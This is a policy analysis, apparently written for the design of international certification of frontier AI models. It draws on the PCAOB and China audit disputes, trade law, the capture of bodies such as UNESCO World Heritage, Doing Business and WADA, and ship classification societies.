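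The auditors' withdrawal did not stop anyone from buying goods from Xinjiang. The United States later added market pressure by presuming that these goods involve forced labour and blocking them unless the importer proves otherwise.

The disputes differed in what an honest inspection would reveal. The PCAOB wanted to know whether accountants had done their work properly, and any state secrets in the files were incidental. The auditors in Xinjiang were asking about the government's own policy. Procedures for handling sensitive documents could ease China's concerns about the accounting inspections, but they could not help in Xinjiang if the government wanted to prevent the finding itself.

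### A simple bargaining model

Suppose that admitting inspectors would cost a host state *c*, including exposed secrets and lost prestige. If it refuses, the market state excludes its companies with probability *p*, and exclusion would cost the host *L*. A host that cares only about the expected cost admits the inspectors when

*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose the host state loses *c* = 4 by admitting auditors and *L* = 10 if it is excluded from the market. If refusing auditors carries a 0.3 chance of exclusion, the expected loss from refusing is 3, which is less than 4, so the host refuses. At a 0.6 chance the expected loss is 6, so it admits them. The two losses are equal when the chance of exclusion is *c*/*L*, which is 0.4 here.

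The market state can therefore raise *p*, raise *L* or lower *c*. In China's case, the 2020 Act raised *p* by taking much of the decision away from officials who might have preferred another round of talks. The "view only" procedures lowered *c*. If similar procedures lowered *c* from 4 to 2.5 in the example, the host would admit inspectors even if the chance of exclusion were 0.3.

Besides admitting inspectors to all its companies or refusing them, the host can withdraw its most sensitive companies from the market and admit inspectors to the rest. Suppose the sensitive companies account for 3 of the 4 units of disclosure cost but only 1 of the 10 units of market loss. The host then loses 1 unit for certain by withdrawing them and has a disclosure cost of 1 for the rest, for a total of 2. This is less than the 4 units for full admission or the expected 3 for refusing with a 0.3 chance of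 exclusion. A threat too weak to secure full access can therefore still produce a partial inspection, but one that leaves out what the inspectors most wanted to see.

In Xinjiang, disclosure may have been more damaging to the host state than any loss of clothing exports. If *c*, the harm from disclosure, were 30 and *L*, the loss from exclusion, were only 10, even certain exclusion would not persuade the host to admit auditors.

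The model treats the host as a single decision-maker, although the companies bear most of the loss and the security services may care little about exports. It also leaves out the possibility that giving way to one threat will encourage another, which would add to *c*. A host may refuse to compromise on some questions of sovereignty however large the loss, in which case the calculation does not apply.

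### What changes with AI

Disclosure is more damaging when the inspection of a frontier model goes deeper, so a modest threat of losing a market might be enough to secure an AAL-1 audit but not a deeper one.

A market state would also be in a weaker position than the United States was over accounting. The invented numbers below illustrate why.

| Situation | *c* | *L* | *p* | Expected loss | Host's choice |
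|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, as in the example above | 4 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | Admits |
| Host is also the largest market | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| Buyers lack substitutes | 4 | 20 | 0.15 | 3 | Refuses |
| Host can retaliate | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Refuses |

#### When the host is the largest market

Chinese companies went to New York to raise money that was harder to raise at home. An American developer with most of its customers in the United States loses less if one foreign market closes, and in the table even certain exclusion is not enough to make the host admit auditors. Several market states could act together. If three could impose losses of 3, 3 and 2, and their joint threat had a 0.6 chance of being carried out, the expected loss would be 4.8 and the host would admit auditors. But each state would be tempted to make its own deal and get the model while the others went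 without.

The American government may also care less about foreign sales than American companies do. It kept its June 2026 order in place for more than two weeks even though Anthropic had responded by shutting off Fable 5 everywhere, so a European threat to stop sales in Europe alone might not persuade it to admit auditors.

#### When buyers lack substitutes

If hospitals and banks depend on a model, its developer has more revenue to lose. But excluding it would also hurt the market state, so the threat becomes less believable. In the table, the possible loss doubles to 20 but the chance of exclusion falls to 0.15, and the host refuses to admit auditors. American investors who lost their Chinese shares could have bought others, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model may need months to switch, and the alternatives may come from developers under the same government.

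A market state can carry out its threat with less disruption to itself by applying it only to new models or new contracts, so that existing services keep running. It can also support alternatives before it needs them. Chinese models with downloadable weights are one option, and a certifier can examine those weights without China's permission. But these models may be less capable, and buyers would have to judge a different set of security risks.

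Congress first gave China three years to admit inspectors, which was reasonable for companies that stay listed for decades. But developers replace frontier models within months, so the system inspectors wanted to see could go through several generations before a three-year deadline passed.

#### When the host can retaliate

The market state can also lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose it would gain 5 in safety and reputation by excluding an uninspected model, and lose 3 by going without the model. Carrying out the threat would leave it 2 better off. If the host responded with tariffs that cost it another 4, it would end up 2 worse off instead. A host that knows this has little reason to believe the threat.

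In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. A European government that wanted to exclude an American model would have to consider the risk to its car exports and its supply of AI chips, even though the EU has the legal power to restrict the model. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law lets it respond to such pressure with measures of its own, which could make retaliation more costly for the United States if member states were willing to use the law.

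#### What a successful threat would reach

Even a successful threat gives auditors access only to the systems a developer wants to sell. A company could submit its public model for certification and keep a more capable one for its own staff and its government, much as the state-owned companies left New York before the inspectors arrived. If the withheld model is the most dangerous, foreign buyers could receive a sound certificate for the version they use and still be at risk from one that nobody outside the host state has examined.

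### How far trade law limits the threat

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) governs mandatory product requirements and the procedures for checking that products meet them. It lets governments require certification for purposes such as safety and national security, but under several conditions:

- a government must not treat foreign suppliers less favourably than domestic ones, or one foreign country's suppliers less favourably than another's, in comparable situations;
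- its checks must not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that the product complies;
- it must normally base its procedures on international guides where suitable ones exist;
- it must usually notify other members of a new procedure in advance and consider their comments.

A state would find it harder to defend a rule against models from a named country than a rule against all models that competent assessors have been unable to examine. It would have to apply the second rule to its own developers too. It should also ask only for the access its standard needs, because demanding a model's weights would look excessive if assessors could answer the same question by testing the model through a programming interface.

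From 2014 Russia suspended certificates for Ukrainian railway equipment, saying it was too dangerous for its inspectors to visit the producers. In 2018 a WTO panel accepted that conditions in Ukraine could put its suppliers in a different situation from other suppliers. In 2020 the Appellate Body held that the panel should have looked at the particular suppliers and where their factories were, instead of relying on the general situation in the country. By the same reasoning, a market state would do better to show that a host had blocked inspection of a particular developer than to assume that inspectors could not reach any of the host's developers.

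The TBT Agreement may not often apply to AI, because it covers goods, such as a surgical robot with a model inside. A chatbot that answers from a foreign data centre looks more like a service. Services fall under a separate agreement, where many of a country's duties depend on what it has promised for each sector. That agreement has an exception for measures that protect investors, which would have helped the United States if China had challenged the trading ban. It has no comparable exception for AI safety, though a general one covers measures necessary to protect life and health.

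Some regional trade agreements are more specific. The one between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding access to source code as a condition of sale, but lets regulators and courts require access for a specific investigation or inspection. A routine audit by a private certifier might not qualify for this exception, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

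Both sides could also invoke national security. The main WTO agreement on goods lets a state take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and that the state had to invoke the exception in good faith. The United States rejects this kind of review. The same agreement and the TBT Agreement say that a state need not provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A host could rely on this provision to withhold details of a model, but it does not oblige the market state to accept a model that nobody has checked.

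A WTO ruling might not settle a dispute over market access. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019, partly because the United States has blocked appointments. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. The EU and China have joined an interim appeal system, but the United States has not. If the EU excluded an uninspected American model, the United States could impose tariffs long before a panel decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

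## How have states captured the bodies that confer status?

A state that lets inspectors in can still try to control what happens to their findings. A body is captured when the states or organisations whose status it decides come to control or steer it. Governments have tried to capture such bodies by voting on their own cases, using money as leverage, pressing staff to change results, controlling the evidence and influencing who judges them. The World Heritage Committee, the World Bank, the global alliance of human rights institutions and the World Anti-Doping Agency have each faced at least one of these tactics.

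### Votes at the World Heritage Committee

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, keeps a list of places of "outstanding universal value". Governments want their sites listed because a listing brings prestige and tourists. After a government nominates a site, outside experts study the proposal and visit. They come from the International Council on Monuments and Sites for cultural sites and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) for natural ones. The experts can recommend that the World Heritage Committee inscribe the site on the list, refer the proposal back for minor changes, defer it for major ones, or reject it. The Committee, made up of 21 states elected for four-year terms by the members of the World Heritage treaty, can ignore the advice.

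*The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, 2016) compares experts' advice with the World Heritage Committee's decisions on 290 nominations between 2003 and 2012.

| Experts' advice | Nominations | Inscribed | Referred | Deferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inscribe | 159 | 154 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Refer | 31 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Defer | 80 | 33 | 19 | 27 | 1 |
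| Reject | 20 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

The Committee nearly always agreed when the experts favoured a site. When the experts did not, the Committee gave the country a better result than they had advised in 89 of 131 cases, about two-thirds, and listed 59 of those sites immediately. It was harsher than the experts only seven times in the ten years.

Experts can be wrong, so these numbers alone do not prove capture. The study therefore tested whether facts unrelated to a site's quality predicted the upgrades. Holding other factors constant, countries that depended more on tourism were more likely to get an upgrade, as were those that sent larger delegations. A seat on the Committee raised the chance by about 15 percentage points, though this effect was only weakly statistically significant and disappeared in a more detailed version of the statistical model. A country's population and income per person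 made no clear difference.

The paper also analyzes 1,790 statements that Committee members made about other countries' nominations. Members were more likely to support a country if the two voted alike at the UN General Assembly. Trade ties were also associated with support in some versions of the analysis. Honest disagreement about a site's merits should not follow these patterns.

The study makes it hard to believe that the Committee was simply correcting the experts' mistakes, but it cannot show that any particular upgrade was a favour. Much of the bargaining takes place outside the meeting, and governments may send more delegates when they already expect to win.

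More recent data suggest that the Committee has moved further from the experts. Patry and Jiang (2025), in *Measuring Divergence*, treat the four possible outcomes as steps on a ladder and consider only the sites that experts did not recommend for inscription. They then calculate

concordance = 1 − (steps the Committee moved up ÷ steps it could have moved up)

The concordance score is 100% if the Committee followed all the advice and 0% if it inscribed every site. In 2010 the Committee considered 16 nominations that the experts had not endorsed and moved 13 up, by a total of 17.5 steps out of a possible 29.5 for all 16, for a score of 41%. The score averaged in the 60% range in the mid-2000s and has been around 25% in recent years. Overall agreement is higher because the score leaves out sites that the experts endorsed.

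Christoph Brumann, an anthropologist who has observed several Committee sessions, writes in *Capturing the Supra-State* (2022) that ambassadors to UNESCO in Paris arrange the upgrades by promising one another support before a session. The Committee then usually decides by consensus. He traces the change to the 2010 session, when a majority first challenged the experts on a large scale. In the following years, lenient countries replaced most of the strict ones on the Committee.

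### How Australia kept the reef off the Danger List

The Committee can also put a listed site on its List of World Heritage in Danger. The official purpose is to attract help, but most governments see it as a mark of shame. In June 2021 UNESCO recommended adding Australia's Great Barrier Reef to the list. ANU's *Great Barrier Reef escapes ‘in danger’ listing after intense Australian lobby* (2021) attributes the recommendation to major coral bleaching in 2016, 2017 and 2020 and Australia's slowness to act on climate change.

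Australia had a lot to lose, since the Great Barrier Reef had earned an estimated US$4.8 billion a year from tourism before the pandemic (AFP, *Why is the Great Barrier Reef's UNESCO status under discussion?*, 2021). DW reports that the environment minister, Sussan Ley, travelled to more than a dozen countries to seek support. The government also took a group of ambassadors snorkelling on the reef a week before the decision on its UNESCO status (Robertson, *Australia to take ambassadors snorkelling to save Great Barrier Reef status*, 2021).

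Australia was a member of the Committee. The rules forbid members to advocate for their own sites during a session but let them vote on those sites. Australia's delegate nevertheless argued that the Danger List was the wrong response to climate change, which no single country controls. Other members agreed, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, both large producers of fossil fuels. The Committee dropped the listing and agreed to send a monitoring mission instead.

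Other states besides Australia also got their way at that session. Experts had recommended moving seven sites to the Danger List, and Brumann found that the Committee moved none of them. It did remove Liverpool from the World Heritage List, against Britain's wishes. Brumann thinks Britain might have avoided this by organising more support among the members, since Tanzania kept its Selous Game Reserve on the list despite a similar proposal to remove it.

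The experts lost the vote, and the lobbying won a delay, but they could still visit the Great Barrier Reef and publish their findings. A team from UNESCO and IUCN went there in March 2022 and reported in November that climate change had "seriously impacted" the reef, according to China Daily's *Great Barrier Reef living on borrowed time*.

In July 2026 the Committee again decided not to put the reef on the Danger List. This time it approved a draft from UNESCO's World Heritage Centre, according to the Australian Marine Conservation Society's *World Heritage Committee keeps Great Barrier Reef in its sights* (2026). The Committee commended Australia's conservation work, and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority expects to contribute to further reports in 2028 and 2029. Australia may have earned the gentler draft, or the officials who wrote it may have been reluctant to propose a listing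 that members would reject. If officials adjust their advice for that reason, the concordance score would rise even though the experts had become less independent.

### Money and staff pressure at Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank's staff compiled it, so no committee of governments voted on the results. But the Bank gets its capital from governments, and the managers who negotiated with them also had authority over those staff.

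In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the index. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase. Staff tried several ways to improve the ranking, including adding data for Hong Kong. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes an account that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became "directly involved" when these efforts failed. Staff changed the indicators for how easily people could start a business, pay taxes, and use legal rights to get credit, and China finished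 78th.

Georgieva later thanked the senior director of the Bank's research arm for doing his "bit for multilateralism". CFO reports that he took this to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations. The findings do not show that China offered money for a better ranking, and the Bank's need for Chinese support seems to have been enough to make its managers act.

Saudi Arabia provides only 2.7% of members' contributions to the Bank, but it also pays the Bank for lucrative advisory work, according to Verdict. When staff found that Jordan was about to rank above Saudi Arabia as the most improved country, managers told them to raise the Saudi score, and they altered the data to do it.

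Georgieva, who was heading the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time WilmerHale reported, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The senior director, Shanta Devarajan, later said he had not felt pressured to change the data. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, found that the evidence did not conclusively show Georgieva had acted improperly, and kept her in her post. The Bank accepted that the data contained irregularities, but her personal responsibility remains in dispute.

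The Bank had received a warning years earlier, when its chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly questioned Chile's rankings in January 2018. He resigned 12 days later. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer recalls worrying about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. According to the Center for Global Development, the issue then faded until another whistleblower came forward in 2020.

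Internal reporting eventually worked. The World Bank paused the index after staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, ordered several reviews and discontinued it in September 2021. But China had benefited from its improved ranking for nearly three years, and countries that had reformed honestly lost the index too. WilmerHale, an outside law firm, established what had happened, but its investigation came too late to protect the people compiling the rankings. Staff told the firm that they had feared retaliation if they objected.

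### Peers who accredit one another

Many countries have a national human rights institution, a body that the state creates and funds but is supposed to leave alone. The UN's Paris Principles of 1993 require these institutions to be independent and adequately funded, with members from different parts of society. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) gives an institution "A" status if it fully complies and "B" if it partly complies. An institution with "A" status can take part in the alliance's decisions and in the work of the UN Human Rights Council.

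A Sub-Committee on Accreditation reviews each institution, normally every five years, and the United Nations notes that it can begin a special review if an institution's circumstances change. The sub-committee's four members come from institutions with "A" status, one from each of the alliance's regions, and the UN human rights office serves as its secretariat. If the sub-committee recommends a downgrade, the institution keeps its "A" for a year while it tries to show that it complies. The institution can also challenge the recommendation, and the alliance's Bureau may then have to decide.

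Governments can influence the system through the institutions they create, although they don't vote directly. A government that appoints a compliant commission may get a domestic watchdog that does not challenge it and a friendly voice among the international accreditors who judge other such bodies.

India's commission has been in a long dispute of this kind. The sub-committee postponed its decision in 2016, granted "A" status in 2017, and postponed again in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it recommended a downgrade to "B". The Wire reports that the sub-committee was concerned about the commission's independence and effectiveness. The committee that selects the commission's members includes the prime minister and the home minister, and civil society has no formal role in it.

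The Indian commission challenged the recommended downgrade with support from its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, according to a statement by human rights groups that Human Rights Watch (2025) published on 1 December. The groups urged the Bureau, which had yet to rule, to uphold the downgrade. The four counterparts may have thought the recommendation unfair, and their support does not show that their governments told them to help India. But they belong to an alliance that could one day review them, so a foreign observer might doubt their impartiality.

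During the 2024 review, Indian official sources told ThePrint that bodies such as GANHRI were "left-leaning Western institutions". The sub-committee's record makes that charge of bias less convincing. At its second session of 2023, it decided to open special reviews of Great Britain's equality commission and Burundi's institution in early 2024, postponed decisions on Egypt and Uganda, and recommended removing Myanmar's status (GANHRI, 2023).

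Other critics think the sub-committee is too lenient. After Egypt's council received a favourable decision in 2025, a group of organisations complained that neither the council's legal framework nor its practice had materially changed since the previous year's review. According to MENA Rights Group, they asked the alliance to publish its reasons and to consider a special review in 2026 if Egypt did not reform its law.

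The safeguards partly worked in India's case. The sub-committee was willing to recommend a downgrade for a large and influential country, and outside groups could submit evidence that the commission might have left out. But the delays let a government benefit from "A" status for years after the accreditors first raised doubts.

### Russia's control of the laboratory evidence

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules against performance-enhancing drugs and checks that national agencies follow them. It suspended Russia's agency, RUSADA, in 2015 after whistleblowers exposed a state-backed scheme to hide positive tests. In 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data, which could identify the athletes who had cheated.

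RUSADA did not have the data because Russia's Investigative Committee, which investigates crimes, controlled them and had sealed the laboratory. The authorities had consistently refused WADA access to the laboratory's database and samples because of a criminal investigation (The Sports Integrity Initiative, 2021). A prosecutor may have a genuine reason to seal evidence, but a state can also use an investigation to keep inspectors out indefinitely.

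WADA's team finally copied the data in January 2019. Someone in Moscow had already deleted and altered records, backdated files and planted false messages to incriminate Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, who had become a whistleblower. WADA's investigators could detect the changes much more easily because a whistleblower had given them an earlier copy of the database in 2017.

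In December 2019 WADA imposed four years of sanctions. RUSADA disputed them, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland. In December 2020 the arbitrators unanimously found that RUSADA had failed to ensure that WADA received authentic data, but they halved the sanctions to two years. Russia could not host world championships during that time, and its athletes could compete only as neutrals. The court's *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) gives the end date as 16 December 2022.

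RUSADA objected that it had never controlled the database or taken part in the data transfer (Athletics Illustrated, 2020), and that appears to be true. But if WADA could punish only whoever had altered the files, a state could avoid any penalty by keeping evidence in a ministry beyond its anti-doping agency's reach. Making RUSADA responsible for delivering the data closed that gap, though it punished the agency for something its government had done.

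Play the Game (2020), an initiative for better sports governance, argued that the court had watered down sanctions that critics already thought too lenient. The arbitrators said their decision should not be read as validating the Russian authorities' conduct. They had considered proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. There is no public evidence that Russia influenced them, so it is fairer to call the reduction lenient than to call it capture.

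Each side in such a case nominates one arbitrator. The two nominees choose the panel's president from a special list, and the court does not have to disclose how it compiles that list. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) held that this secrecy did not violate the right to a fair hearing. Neither side can choose the whole panel, which is a useful protection, but a losing party would accept the result more easily if it knew how the people on the list were chosen.

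### American money and anti-doping

The United States has used its contributions to pressure WADA. The first Trump administration sought reforms because it was unhappy with the handling of the Russian scandal. The dispute grew after it emerged that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021 and that WADA had accepted China's explanation. Chinese investigators said they had found traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen, and WADA concluded that it could not disprove accidental contamination. WADA had to judge the case largely on evidence that Chinese authorities had gathered.

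The United States withheld its 2024 dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) under President Biden and its 2025 dues under President Trump, according to Steptoe (2026). On 3 February 2026, Trump signed a law that makes payment depend on an audit of WADA by outside anti-doping experts and experienced independent auditors (Fox Mandal, *US Law Makes WADA Funding Contingent on Independent Audit*, 2026). Two days later, WADA rejected the demand and asked the United States to pay (Newsday, 2026).

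The American contribution is about $3.7 million a year, twice as much as any other country pays. Oneindia's *US Government Withholds USD 3.6 Million Funding from World Anti-Doping Agency* put it at about 6% of WADA's budget in 2024. The rest of WADA's income comes from the sports movement and other governments, so it could afford to refuse. WADA told AFP that it remained financially strong and that its accounts were already independently audited every year, according to eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*. But the Americans wanted to know whether WADA had handled the swimmers' case properly, which a financial audit would not necessarily show.

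Withholding money can also be a reasonable way to hold an international body to account. Congress asked for an audit, not a particular verdict on the swimmers, and both parties supported the request. WADA might have strengthened its reputation by agreeing. But if it accepted one government's terms, other governments could set their own conditions, and some might want more than an audit.

WADA's rules bar countries that do not pay their dues from having representatives on its main decision-making panels. This discourages countries from withholding dues, but it also keeps a critic that does so off those panels. The penalty does not stop American athletes from competing, according to the US Anti-Doping Agency's *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*.

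### Which safeguards held

| Route | Case | Main safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | World Heritage | Published expert advice | Mostly failed: members may ignore it and vote on their own sites |
| Money | Doing Business | Staff economists, not governments, set the rankings | Failed: their managers were also seeking capital |
| Money | US dues to WADA | Many funders | Held: WADA could do without the American share |
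| Staff pressure | Doing Business | Internal reporting and an outside investigation | Worked late: the rankings were already public |
| Control of evidence | Moscow laboratory | An earlier copy, and a duty to deliver authentic data | Partly held: exposed the tampering but could not restore everything |
| Choice of accreditor | Human rights institutions | Regional seats, a UN secretariat and a right of challenge | Mixed: produced a recommendation against India, but slowly |

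The safeguards that held depended little on the goodwill of the state concerned. Russia could not alter the copy of the database that WADA already had, and the United States could not stop other governments from paying their dues. By contrast, the World Heritage Committee relied on states to put expert advice ahead of their own interests, and Doing Business relied on junior staff to resist their managers.

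The investigation of Doing Business came years after the first altered ranking. A certifier of frontier models would need to discover pressure on its staff sooner, while the certificate was still in use.

Four cases cannot show how common capture is. People know about the manipulation of Doing Business because a whistleblower came forward, and about the tampering with the Moscow files because an earlier copy existed. Successful capture may leave no such evidence. World Heritage is easier to study because the experts publish their advice before the Committee meets, so anyone can compare it with the Committee's decision.

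### The case for political members

Letting experts decide everything has drawbacks, because experts cannot compel a state to admit them and usually have little money of their own. More than 190 states have joined the World Heritage Convention, partly because member states decide what happens under it. They nominate their own sites, pay for most of the conservation and accept visits from monitors. A committee of scientists could have put the Great Barrier Reef on the Danger List in 2021, but it could not have made Australia cut pollution.

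Governments can also act on a warning in ways that experts cannot. Three days before the 2021 session, Italy banned cruise ships from the canals and basin in the centre of Venice. The press reported that Italy hoped to keep the city off the Danger List. The Committee then rejected the listing, but the threat seems to have produced a ban that years of expert advice had not. WADA likewise depends on governments for part of its budget and for police and customs powers that sports organisations lack.

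Political members may also notice when expert standards favour rich countries. Bertacchini and colleagues found that experts tended to give higher-income countries better recommendations, probably because those countries could spend more on conservation and on preparing their nominations. A poorer state might reasonably want members who would look beyond a badly prepared proposal. But political members' decisions have not done much to balance the list. Brumann found that European sites still dominated the new listings in 2021, and that states from the Global South helped maintain that dominance.

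If a state stays only because other members will overrule any unwelcome finding, its consent is worth little to anyone who relies on the result. The case for involving political members is therefore stronger in setting standards, providing money and enforcing decisions than in judging individual cases, especially their own. Some proposals for AI would use voting and funding rules to separate these roles. That would require governments to give up control over some of the decisions they care about most, which the World Heritage Committee's members have shown little willingness to do.

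## What happens when states choose the certifier or create a rival certificate?

A government that cannot influence an existing certifier can appoint a different one or set up its own. In shipping, governments appoint private certifiers, and shipowners can choose both the government and the certifier. That choice helped unsafe ships stay at sea, and ports had to start doing their own checks. In palm oil, Indonesia and Malaysia created state certificates alongside a private international one. Many more plantations now meet some standard, but foreign buyers trust the state certificates less.

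### How a ship gets its certificates

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as the flag state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must control the safety of its ships and have a qualified surveyor examine each one before registration and at intervals afterwards. The main treaty on safety at sea lets the flag state entrust this work to a private classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or Italy's RINA. The process usually goes as follows:

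1. The owner chooses a classification society, which checks the ship against its own technical rules and issues a class certificate.
2. The owner chooses a flag.
3. A society that the flag state recognises, often the same one, checks the ship against the international safety treaties and issues certificates on the state's behalf.
4. The society repeats its surveys. If it finds a serious fault that the owner does not correct, it should withdraw the certificate and tell the flag state.

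The flag state remains responsible for the quality of the surveys, but the owner pays for them. An owner who dislikes a society's demands can hire another society or register the ship elsewhere. Societies that want fees and states that want ships on their registers both have a reason to accommodate owners.

### The *Erika*

In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke in two off Brittany and polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. According to CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, the official French investigation, the ship had sailed under eight names and three open-registry flags (flags available to foreign owners). Four classification societies had classed it in 24 years. The investigators never established with certainty who ultimately owned it.

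In April 1997 the French society Bureau Veritas found two of the ship's ballast tanks in unacceptable condition. In February 1998 RINA examined the ship because the owners were considering changing societies. Some of the deck plating had lost between 18% and 68% of its thickness, and RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs. The ship went to a yard in Montenegro that June, and RINA took over from Bureau Veritas, surveyed the ship there and gave it the highest class. Technicians measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which the French investigators thought too few for a ship of that size.

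On 24 November 1999 RINA finished an annual survey of the ship. Its surveyor had noticed thinning steel in the same ballast tanks but did not measure it. RINA gave the owners until January to have it measured, but the ship sank 18 days after the survey ended.

Malta had let the classification societies issue its certificates. CPEM mentions one flag-state survey in the ship's last year, carried out by a company the owners paid. ITIC's *Erika* (2024) recounts that French courts later found RINA liable for negligent certification. Court-appointed experts had concluded that RINA should have detected the corrosion in 1999. RINA had maintained after the sinking that it acted correctly, but it paid €35.8 million towards damage of roughly €500 million.

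RINA had already turned the *Erika* away once, so the case does not prove that it lowered its standards to win a customer. But information about the ship's history could be lost each time it changed classification society. Marine Link reports that RINA had not gathered information on structural problems in the *Erika*'s sister ships, and that RINA officials later urged societies to share everything they knew when a ship changed class. Marine Link's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that RINA also withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000 after new internal checks, which suggests it had been keeping some owners it could have refused.

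### Ports check for themselves

A state whose coast is at risk can inspect foreign ships itself instead of trusting the flag state. When a foreign ship enters port, the state's inspectors can board it, check its papers and condition, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. European and Canadian maritime authorities coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding.

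Port inspectors checked the *Erika* 16 times between 1991 and 1999, and its flag state inspected it twice, according to the New Zealand law firm Hesketh Henry. Ports in the Paris group detained the ship twice. But port inspectors never examined its internal structure thoroughly, because tanks are hard to enter while a ship is loading or unloading. After the disaster, the EU required more thorough inspections of older tankers and barred some repeatedly detained ships from its ports.

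Member authorities of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 ship inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found faults during 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. The detention rate rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18%, well above its level before the pandemic.

The group also publishes a White, Grey and Black List of flags, based on three years of inspections. The current edition, in use since 1 July 2026, has 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The Paris MoU (2026) rates only flags with at least 30 inspections in that period. It calculates two limits for each flag:

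limits = *N* × *p* ± (0.5 + *z* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

*N* is the number of inspections, *p* is the detention rate the group will tolerate, set at 7%, and *z* is 1.645, which allows for chance at a 95% confidence level. More detentions than the upper limit put a flag on the Black List, and fewer than the lower limit put it on the White List. Inspectors examined Comoros-flagged ships 254 times and detained them 59 times, compared with about 18 expected detentions at the 7% rate and an upper limit of 25.

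A flag can be on the White List with a detention rate above the average, which is close to 4%. Panama is on it with 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, a rate of 5.9%. The limit for a flag with that many inspections is 369 detentions, based on a generous yardstick of 7%.

The lists affect how often ships are inspected. According to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, they feed into each ship's risk profile, and a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization. An owner who moves a ship to a badly performing flag can therefore expect more inspections and delays.

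The Paris group also rates classification societies, counting only detentions for faults it attributes to the society. Over three years, the Norwegian society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273, a rate more than 25 times as high. RINA is now in the top category. Malta, itself a member of the group, is on the White List.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in shipping is due to port inspections. The equivalent group in Asia and the Pacific claims that the fall in casualties correlates strongly with detention rates, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But ships have also become better designed over the years, which may explain some of the fall.

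Port inspections miss ships that pass along a coast without calling at a port. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) also describes a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. A performance list can lower the value of a weak flag, but an owner can respond by claiming a flag the ship isn't registered under.

### Does a certifier share the state's immunity?

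A state is generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over its sovereign acts. If a private company that certifies on a state's behalf shared this immunity, people harmed by a carelessly issued certificate might have nobody to sue.

The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in February 2006. The sinking killed 1,097 people, according to the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment No 28180-20* (2020). The ship flew Panama's flag, and RINA had classed and certified it. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters. RINA replied that Italian courts had no jurisdiction because it had acted for Panama.

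In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), on a referral from a Genoa court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's immunity depends on whether it used powers that go beyond the ordinary law between private parties. Delegation by a state is not enough, and neither is acting in the state's interest or for a public purpose such as passenger safety.

On the facts before the court, RINA had not exercised public powers. It worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and Panama kept the power to choose and interpret the technical requirements. RINA could withdraw a certificate, and the ship might then be unable to sail, but the law, not RINA, imposed that penalty. The court left it to the Italian judges to make the final check of these facts.

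That December, Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation ruled against RINA in a case over the same sinking, after two lower courts had granted it immunity, according to the claimants' *Comunicato stampa Sentenza naufragio nave Al Salam Boccaccio 98* (2022). The case then returned to Genoa to be heard on its merits. *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (Preve, 2026) reports that court-appointed experts concluded that RINA's checks had been negligent and that it had issued certificates improperly.

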